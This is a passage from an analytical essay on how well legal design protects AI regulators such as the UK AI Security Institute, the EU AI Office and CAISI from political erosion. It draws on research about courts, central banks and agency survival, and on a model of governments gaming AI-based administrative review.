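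National governments cannot instruct the AI Office, because it is part of the European Commission and the EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from any government. This protects the office against a single hostile government like the one Hungary's regulators faced, but not against pressure from inside the Commission, which announced a plan in February 2025 to mobilise €200 billion of investment in AI. The office is also responsible for both encouraging AI development and enforcing the AI Act. The United States and Japan both stopped combining these two roles in nuclear regulation.

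The office's powers are much stronger than the UK institute's. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from the developers of general-purpose models, test the models itself or through outside experts, and order a developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw a model. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Even if the White House would prefer a developer to wait, the developer cannot lawfully refuse the Commission access to a model it sells in the EU. But a model available only to US organisations would probably fall outside the AI Act.

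The Act requires the Commission to entrust enforcement to the office, but the Commission keeps its power to organise its own departments. A future Commission could therefore shrink the office or fold it into another unit without asking the European Parliament. Developers' legal duties would remain, but the Commission could enforce them less. A developer can challenge a fine in court, but an outsider would struggle to make the Commission open a case.

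### National authorities and the scientific panel

National authorities enforce most of the Act's other rules, such as those on AI that sorts job applications. The Act requires them to act independently and without bias, but it doesn't set fixed terms for their heads or grounds for dismissing them. It also lacks the phrase "complete independence", which the EU's top court relied on in its rulings about data protection authorities. A government that put its AI authority under a ministry could make the untested argument that lawmakers left out "complete" on purpose.

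An exception is AI used in policing, border control, the courts and elections, for which countries must generally appoint either their data protection authority or a body that meets the same conditions. The stricter standard therefore applies where governments have the most obvious reason to want a compliant regulator.

The Act also requires countries to give their authorities enough money and staff who understand AI, and to report on both to the Commission every two years. Those reports could reveal a loss of capacity early if the Commission reads them critically. No equivalent rule protects the AI Office. Its head has a superior and its staff belong to the Commission, much like the Austrian data protection authority, whose head and staff were part of a larger government body and which failed the court's independence test in 2012.

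A scientific panel of independent experts partly makes up for this. Its members must be independent of AI developers and, when advising the office, may "neither seek nor take instructions from anyone". If they suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, they can send the office a "qualified alert". The Commission may then investigate, after informing a board of member state representatives.

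The Commission does not have to investigate when the expert panel issues an alert, and it also selects the panel's members. But an alert would put the experts' warning on record, and if the Commission acted on it, the governments of all 27 EU member states would know. Neither the UK institute nor CAISI has an outside group with a legal right to raise an alarm.

### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of changes to EU digital law known as the Digital Omnibus. The part on AI mainly postponed the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education and credit scoring. The final text moved the start date for those rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. It also banned AI tools that make sexual images of people without their consent,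 and gave the makers of existing systems until 2 December 2026 to mark AI-generated content.

Supporters of the delay pointed out that the technical standards companies were supposed to follow were late, and that several countries had missed the deadline for naming their authorities. Opponents replied that the Commission had not carried out a full impact assessment, and that people would wait 16 months longer for protection against unfair automated decisions. Both sides have a point. Companies can't easily comply with standards that don't exist, but a first postponement makes a second one easier to request.

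Legality doesn't show whether such a change is erosion or ordinary policy, since Hungary's parliament voted for nearly everything Fidesz did. It is more useful to ask whether the change affects what companies must do, or who can check whether they do it and report the findings. An elected legislature is entitled to delay a rule, and a later legislature can bring the date forward again. But if the inspectors are gone or cannot publish, voters lose the information they need to judge either decision.

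The Omnibus is mostly policy revision by this standard. It did not change the dates for general-purpose models, so the AI Office's enforcement powers began on schedule in August 2026. It also extended the office's supervision to many AI systems that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model. Parliament and the member states debated the changes in public and amended them.

Legislators also set fixed dates for the high-risk rules, an amendment that matters more for the institution than the delay does. Under the Commission's proposal, the rules would have started some months after the Commission decided that enough standards and guidance were ready, or on the later dates at the latest. This would have let the Commission, which is responsible for promoting AI, control when the rules took effect.

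Repeated delays could still become erosion, for instance if national authorities hired specialists in 2026, had nothing for them to enforce, and lost them before the rules began. The UK's 2025 name change was also mainly a policy revision, though ministers made it without a vote. The halt in CAISI's reports is much closer to erosion, because US policy still called for testing AI models while the public stopped seeing most of the results.

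### The three bodies compared

| | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Office | CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | None | The AI Act gives powers to the Commission, which entrusts them to the office | None, with bills pending |
| Money | Roughly six to eight times CAISI's budget, set by ministers | Part of the Commission's budget | $10 million a year, plus a temporary loan |
| Access to models | Voluntary, and exposed to US pressure | Legal right for models on the EU market | Voluntary |
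| Publication | Regular in 2026, with no legal duty | Must list the riskiest models, but has no general duty to publish its tests | Mostly stopped in June 2026 |
| Appointments | Civil service recruitment, with exceptions | The Commission appoints the head and selects the scientific panel | The commerce secretary, with White House intervention |

Neither the UK institute nor CAISI has a statute, so the lack of one can't explain why the UK institute kept publishing and CAISI mostly did not. Funding is a better explanation, since an institute that can afford many specialists can do secret work for its government and still write public reports. But the funding may itself result from the government's interest in the institute's work. Governments usually pay for findings they want, and Burnham had an obvious use for the UK institute's findings.

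British recruitment rules could also matter, since they make a removal like Collin Burns's at CAISI harder. The two governments also had different relations with the companies. The US government was in open conflict with Anthropic and saw its models as a national asset to secure. Most of the models the UK institute tests belong to foreign companies, so a bad result does a British minister little harm. The exception is Google DeepMind, which is based in London but has an American owner.

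The AI Office provides little evidence for this comparison yet. By December 2026 it had held enforcement powers for only four months, too short a time to show how the Commission would treat a European developer it had helped to fund.

Comparing three young bodies cannot show which of these differences mattered, because the bodies differ in all of these ways at once and each has faced only one or two serious tests. A change of government in Britain would be more informative. If a prime minister with no interest in AI safety took over and the institute kept publishing with the same budget and staff, that would suggest its recruitment rules and professional habits were important. If it stopped publishing within a year, its record in 2026 would seem to have depended mostly on having ministers who wanted to hear from it.

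## Which design features held, and under what conditions

Three AI bodies are too few to show whether funding, appointment rules or legal status does most to protect an institution. There are far more courts, regulators and central banks, so researchers can compare those that have a particular protection with those that don't.

### Legal rules and actual independence

Scholars have long disagreed about whether written guarantees make judges more independent, with some finding no relationship and others a close one. *Does De Jure Judicial Independence Really Matter?* (Melton and Ginsburg, 2014) compared constitutional protections, including secure salaries, long terms and an explicit statement that the courts are independent, with measures of how independently courts behaved. Only the rules for selecting and removing judges made courts more independent in practice, and only when the two were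 combined.

Judicial independence plausibly requires both secure tenure and appointment by several parties. Judges chosen by several parties will be cautious if a government can easily dismiss them, and judges who are hard to dismiss may still be loyal to a party that chose them all. Hungary's Media Council had secure nine-year terms, but the governing side had picked every member.

Written rules protecting judges had the strongest effect under authoritarian governments and where other institutions already checked the executive. The result for authoritarian governments is surprising, since they could presumably ignore the rules. Perhaps written rules add less in a healthy democracy because elections and professional custom already protect judges there.

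Hanretty and Koop (2012), in *Shall the law set them free?*, studied regulatory agencies in Western Europe. Because political pressure is hard to observe, they measured independence indirectly, using data on the appointment of agencies' chief executives. Agencies with stronger legal protection were more independent in practice, but the rule of law and the number of veto players (parties or institutions that can block a change) also mattered. The same statute would therefore probably protect a regulator better under a coalition government with respected courts than under a single dominant party.

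Appointments are an imperfect measure, because a chief executive can keep the job by avoiding decisions that anger ministers. Parties also adapt to strong legal protection by choosing officials more carefully. In Western Europe, people with ties to a governing party have been more likely to get the top jobs at regulators with more formal independence than at those with less.

### Central bank governors and Turkey

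Researchers often judge a central bank's actual independence by how frequently its governor changes. Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992) scored the central bank laws of 72 countries. Greater legal independence was associated with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing countries, where more frequent changes of governor were associated with higher inflation.

Dreher, de Haan and Sturm (2010) later studied central bank governors in 137 countries since 1970. Governors were more likely to lose their posts during political instability, around elections and when inflation was high. Inflation can therefore cause dismissals as well as result from them, so turnover is only a rough measure of independence.

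In Turkey, the law had given the central bank governor a fixed term and allowed dismissal only on narrow grounds. In July 2018, as the country moved to a presidential system, decrees gave the president sole power to appoint the governor and removed much of this protection. President Erdoğan, who believed that high interest rates cause inflation, dismissed Murat Çetinkaya a year later for refusing to cut them. The next governor lasted 16 months. His successor, Naci Ağbal, lasted less than five months. Erdoğan dismissed him in March 2021, two days after he raised the main rate from 17 to 19 per cent.

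The Turkish lira fell by up to 15 per cent when markets reopened. The new governor cut rates anyway, and official inflation passed 85 per cent in October 2022. After winning re-election in 2023, Erdoğan appointed a governor who raised the main rate from 8.5 per cent to 45 per cent by January 2024. The bank had no more legal protection than before, so it could raise rates only because the president had changed his mind.

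Turkey also shows the limits of relying on markets to punish governments. Investors reacted within hours, but the policy changed only after more than two years and a severe inflation crisis. If a government dismissed the head of an AI testing body, no exchange rate would fall, and the harm might not appear until a dangerous model was already in use.

### How long US agencies last

David Lewis, a political scientist, tested whether agencies last longer when the law limits the president's control over them. Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, used data on 423 US agencies created between 1946 and 1997, of which 250 had closed by the end of the period. He fitted a model of the form

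$$\ln T=\beta_0+\sum_k\beta_kx_k+\sigma\varepsilon$$

where $T$ is the number of years until an agency closed, $x_k$ is 1 if it had feature $k$ and 0 if it did not, and $\sigma\varepsilon$ is random variation. Having a feature multiplies an agency's expected life by $e^{\beta_k}$. The model also allows for agencies that were still open in 1997.

| Feature | Coefficient (standard error) | Expected life multiplied by |
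|---|---|---|
| Exempt from normal White House budget review | 1.41 (0.52) | 4.1 |
| Limit on members from one party | 1.16 (0.55) | 3.2 |
| Created by statute | 0.49 (0.18) | 1.6 |
| Fixed terms | 0.43 (0.33) | 1.5 |
| Run by a board or commission | −0.69 (0.22) | 0.5 |

Fixed terms had the weakest estimated effect of the protective features, so uncertain that they may have made no difference. Boards didn't last as long as agencies with a single head unless they had other protections. By these estimates, a commission with both fixed terms and party limits would last about two and a half times as long as a single-headed agency with neither, but that figure is rough because only 23 agencies had party limits.

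An agency can survive without staying independent. Lewis would count the Federal Trade Commission as a survivor because it still exists, even though the president can now dismiss its members. He would also count CAISI as one, since he did not treat a new name as a closure. His data leave out research institutions and purely advisory commissions, so the results may not carry over to testing institutes.

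*The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis 2002) found that politics had a large effect on which agencies closed. An agency's estimated risk of closure in a given year was about 67 per cent higher when the president belonged to a different party from the president in office when the agency began. The risk was about twice as high when one party held both the presidency and Congress as when power was divided. Agencies created by statute faced about half the risk of those created by executive action. The UK institute and CAISI were both created by executive action.

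One agency closed this way was the Bureau of Agricultural Economics, which mainly produced figures and forecasts. It had angered members of Congress with unwelcome predictions about cotton prices and offended Southern conservatives with a survey in Mississippi. When the Eisenhower administration took office, its agriculture secretary closed the bureau and split its work between two other agencies. The government kept most of the work, as it usually does after a closure, but the people who had caused offence lost their organisation.

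Between 1989 and 2012, British ministers likewise tended to close executive agencies that earlier ministers had created, and meeting performance targets did not protect an agency. Agencies that depended less on the annual budget were somewhat safer. This suggests that good work may not be enough to protect the UK's AI Security Institute from a new minister who wants to make a mark.

An agency's allies can matter as much as its design. *Policy networks and the US congressional efforts to terminate* (2012) compares four agencies that Congress tried to close in the 1980s and 1990s. Congress closed the airline regulator, the railway regulator and its own adviser on new technology, the Office of Technology Assessment. The National Endowment for the Arts survived because an active network of supporting organisations rallied political support when it was threatened.

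The Office of Technology Assessment is a worrying precedent for AI testing bodies. It published useful reports on technical subjects, but few people outside Congress would have noticed its absence. CAISI does have supporters in Congress and the industry, but by November 2026 they had not gotten it publishing regularly again.

### The selection problem

None of these studies assigned legal protection at random, as the Gujarat experiment did with auditors. Governments that intend to respect an institution are more likely to protect it by law. For example, a country whose politicians dislike interfering with statisticians may pass a strong statistics law, while a country whose politicians interfere often does not. The first country's statisticians will be more independent, but they might have been just as independent without the law.

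A simple comparison can also make protection look weaker than it is. Lewis argues that Congress insulates agencies mainly when it distrusts the current president or expects to distrust a later one. If strong protection is most common where the threat is greatest, protected agencies will face more attacks.

Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing institutions that began in similar circumstances. Lewis adjusted for each agency's function and size, and for whether different parties controlled Congress and the presidency when it began. The main results held, but such adjustments cannot account for an unmeasured custom of leaving experts alone.

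Changes of government are a better test, because the law stays the same while the people who decide whether to respect it change. Hungary in 2010, Mexico after 2018 and the United States in 2025 are informative for this reason, though each is a single case. The UK institute and the EU's AI Office have not faced a test this severe.

### How long a staggered board can hold out

Staggered terms protect a regulator by delaying when a new government can appoint a majority of its members. Suppose an AI regulator has seven seats with seven-year terms, and one term ends each year. A new government that every sitting member opposes would fill one seat a year and reach a majority of four in its fourth year.

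The government can speed this up by adding seats. If it adds $k$ seats and fills them immediately, it has $k+t$ supporters on a board of $7+k$ in year $t$. It has a majority when

$$k+t>\frac{7+k}{2},\qquad\text{or}\qquad t>\frac{7-k}{2}$$

If the appointing authority adds two seats to a seven-member board, it needs five supporters out of nine and gets the fifth in its third year. If it adds eight seats, it immediately has a majority of eight out of fifteen. It also gets an immediate majority if it can dismiss members freely, even without adding seats.

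| Rule or action | When the government gains a majority |
|---|---|
| Seven seats, no changes | Fourth year |
| Two seats added | Third year |
| Eight seats added | At once |
| Free dismissal | At once |
| Another body fills the seats that fall vacant in years two, four and six | Seventh year |

If the other body keeps choosing people who oppose the government, as in the last row, the government fills only the seats that fall vacant in years one, three, five and seven, and gets its fourth supporter in year seven. Sharing appointments therefore nearly doubles the delay in this example, as long as the government cannot take over the other body or add seats.

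In practice, governments often take control sooner than staggered terms alone would suggest. Lewis cites research by Susan Snyder and Barry Weingast which found that presidents gained control of the National Labor Relations Board in about two years on average. The board's five members serve staggered five-year terms, so a president opposed by all five would need three years to gain control if nobody left early. It usually takes less time because presidents inherit some sympathetic members and others resign.

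A government that only wants to stop the regulator's work can do so even sooner. If the seven-seat board needs five members to meet, the government can shut it down in the third year by leaving vacancies unfilled, a year before it could have gained control of the board. Mexico's government did this to the country's transparency institute. Letting members stay until their successors arrive would prevent such a shutdown, but a government that liked the sitting members could then keep them by not naming replacements.

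A four-year delay is useful because it may cover a government's whole first term. But the delay depends on a law that fixes the number of seats and the grounds for dismissal, and on the government lacking the votes to change that law.

### What halted erosion elsewhere

Countries that stopped a leader before democracy collapsed give a better idea of how much institutional design contributed. Ginsburg and Huq (2018) call these cases "near misses" and compare Finland in the early 1930s, Colombia in 2010 and Sri Lanka in 2015.

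Colombia offers the best evidence that design matters. President Álvaro Uribe was very popular and wanted a referendum to change the constitution so that he could seek a third term. In February 2010 the Constitutional Court blocked the referendum by seven votes to two, partly because its organisers had broken campaign finance rules, and Uribe accepted the ruling. The president, the Supreme Court and the Council of State each nominate candidates for three of the court's nine seats, and the Senate elects the judges to single eight-year terms. Rogers also credits the court's broad powers, which let it strike down laws on procedural grounds.

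The outcomes in Finland and Sri Lanka depended more on individuals. When the far-right Lapua movement rebelled in Finland in 1932, the conservative president it had helped into office told the rebels by radio to go home, and the army obeyed him. In Sri Lanka, President Mahinda Rajapaksa had abolished the limit on his terms and removed the chief justice. He lost the 2015 election to Maithripala Sirisena, who had been his health minister until shortly before the vote. The reforms that followed were fragile, and the Rajapaksa family returned to power in 2019.

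Laebens and Lührmann (2021) studied Benin, Ecuador and South Korea, where democracy had eroded for several years without breaking down. They concluded that courts and parliaments were most effective when the leader faced both pressure from protests or the press and competition from electoral opponents or rivals within the ruling party. In South Korea, for instance, President Park Geun-hye faced huge protests over a corruption scandal in 2016. Parliament impeached her with 234 of 300 votes. The opposition could not have reached the required 200 alone, so dozens of members of her own party must have voted against her. The Constitutional Court then unanimously removed her from office.

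In South Korea, too, the president, parliament and chief justice each choose three constitutional judges. Two of these courts had members chosen by three separate sources, which suggests that dividing appointments may have helped and fits what Melton and Ginsburg found about selection rules. But the same cases also had strong opposition movements and leaders who accepted defeat, so they cannot show that the appointment rules were decisive.

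Elections may also interrupt erosion before anyone knows whether the institutions would have held. Rogers describes Brazil's courts as the main barrier to President Bolsonaro, but Bolsonaro lost the 2022 election after a single term, while Orbán governed for sixteen consecutive years. In Poland, PiS lost control of the Senate in 2019. The Senate could delay a bill for 30 days, which gave the opposition and civil society groups time to make their case in public, but it could not stop PiS from passing laws.

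Design features seem to have worked mainly by giving opponents time and a lawful way to act. They could not ensure that anyone would object, as the Democratic senators who defeated Roosevelt's court plan did. Requiring the consent of senators or judges could help protect an AI regulator, but only if some of them were willing to risk a quarrel over a technical agency that few voters know about.

### The main protections compared

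| Feature | Where it held | Where it failed | AI bodies that have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed or staggered terms | US commissions, for most of a century | Hungary in 2011 and 2026; Mexico's regulators | None of the three main bodies |
| Limits on dismissal | A US Federal Reserve governor, so far | US trade and nuclear commissioners; Turkey's central bank | None for the heads of the three main bodies |
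| Appointment by several bodies | Colombia's Constitutional Court; the Senate's resistance to a labour statistics nominee | Hungary under one party; Mexico's empty seats; Poland's refused oaths | None of the three main bodies |
| Protected funding | The US audit board's compulsory fee | Mexico's new competition commission faces a large proposed cut | None yet, though draft US bills would give CAISI fees |
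| Duty or custom of publishing | Brazil's forest data | Poland's unprinted judgments; Argentina's false figures, published on time | Illinois's future audits; the EU AI Office, for its list of the riskiest models |
| External anchor | Mexico's competition policy, in part | Hungary's data commissioner; Poland's Constitutional Tribunal | National AI authorities in the EU |
| Overlapping overseers | Brazil's independent forest maps | Argentina, where rival indices exposed false figures but did not stop them | The UK institute and CAISI, when they test the same model |

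The features that failed often depended on the government doing something, such as filling a seat, publishing a judgment or administering an oath. Nobody could force the government to act, so it could defeat them by doing nothing. Features held better when someone else could act without the government's help. For example, a court kept the Federal Reserve governor in office, senators refused to support a nominee, and foreign researchers could download the satellite images.

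This pattern has exceptions. European judges and the economists who recalculated Argentina's inflation could act freely, but they did not restore the institutions. An outside check seems to protect an institution only if it can change something the government needs, such as a confirmed appointment, or make deception pointless.

Overlapping oversight bodies need to differ from one another to survive the same attack. Rogers cites research by Jenna Bednar that identifies three useful properties. Diverse bodies have different structures and duties, so a single method of capture will not work on all of them. Modular bodies can keep working when one of them is captured. Redundant bodies can take over the task of one that fails. The UK institute and CAISI are somewhat diverse and redundant, but they are less modular than they appear, because a single White House request in September 2026 temporarily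 threatened the UK institute's access to new American models.

The protections also work at different speeds. An outside laboratory with its own access to a model could publish a comparison within days, while a court might take two years to reinstate a director.

### When clear rules help a later government

Detailed written criteria are another common safeguard, because outsiders can easily see when an official departs from them. In *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, Peterson (2026) uses a mathematical model to show how this safeguard could backfire. The model covers AI that governments use to make or review administrative decisions, not the regulation of AI developers.

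A government that wants to use a traditional regulatory agency against its opponents while appearing to obey the law must persuade many officials to interpret the rules selectively, and some may refuse or tell a journalist. If an AI system instead checks each proposed decision against fixed criteria, the government can redraft a decision until it passes, then use the same wording in hundreds of other cases. Peterson calls the boundary between decisions the system passes and those it flags the "alignment surface".

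In the model, a country first establishes safeguards, then adopts AI to make its administration more efficient. A later government, which may be democratic or autocratic, inherits the system. Peterson assumes that the law leaves some actions in a grey area, where an abusive decision can still look legal.

An autocratic government can succeed by openly breaking the law, with probability $F_0$, or by staying within the rules, with probability $p$. In the simpler version of the model, the probabilities are

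$$p=1-e^{-(\mu_0+\eta xs)},\qquad F=1-(1-F_0)(1-p)$$

Here $x$ is how widely the government uses AI, $s$ is how standardised the review process is, and $\mu_0$ is the weakness that exists without AI. The number $\eta$ falls as safeguards improve. $F$ is the chance that at least one of the two routes succeeds and the checks on the government fail.

More standardisation reduces $F_0$, since consistent records make open abuse easier to detect, but it also increases $p$, since a predictable review process is easier to learn. Peterson assumes that each further step of standardisation reduces $F_0$ by less, because the early steps catch the most blatant violations.

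Some invented numbers show the result. Let $\mu_0=0$, $\eta x=0.5$ and $F_0=0.6e^{-4s}$.

| Standardisation, $s$ | Open abuse succeeds | Abuse within the rules succeeds | Either succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 0% | 60% |
| 0.25 | 22% | 12% | 31% |
| 0.5 | 8% | 22% | 28% |
| 0.75 | 3% | 31% | 33% |
| 1 | 1% | 39% | 40% |

The total risk falls by more than half at first, then rises once the rules have deterred most open abuse. If the government used AI only a fifth as widely, moving from $s=0.5$ to $s=1$ would still reduce the total risk, from about 13 to 11 per cent. Standardisation is therefore most dangerous where a government relies heavily on the system.

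Peterson also finds that temporary pressure to cut costs can do lasting damage. A government under pressure expands its use of AI faster than it expands its safeguards. When the pressure passes, a later democratic government may repair only part of the system, because rebuilding all of it would cost too much.

The central assumption is that standardisation does not shrink the grey area quickly. Peterson acknowledges that if clearer rules settled enough of the disputed cases, the danger could disappear. The basic model also assumes the two routes to abuse are independent, although a government that captured the courts lawfully would then find open abuse easier. The model contains no data from real governments, so it shows that the problem is possible but not how common it is.

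Peterson distinguishes auditability, which helps outsiders examine decisions, from standardisation, which helps insiders predict what will pass. In the model, auditability only reduces the risk and standardisation only increases it, but reforms usually bring both. Peterson suggests that a government could keep full records for courts and auditors while limiting how many drafts an official may submit for review. It could also separate the reviewers from the officials who carry out decisions, and let courts reverse harmful decisions quickly.

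The argument applies to AI regulators only by analogy. A detailed checklist for licensing models would make it harder to refuse a safe application for political reasons, but a government that favors the developer could also use it to approve a dangerous model without breaking the rules. Vague criteria are not obviously safer, since Hungary's Media Council relied on its discretion over which mistakes should disqualify a radio station. A regulator could publish its standards and reasons but keep some test questions secret and change them often, so that developers and ministers couldn't know in advance exactly what would pass.
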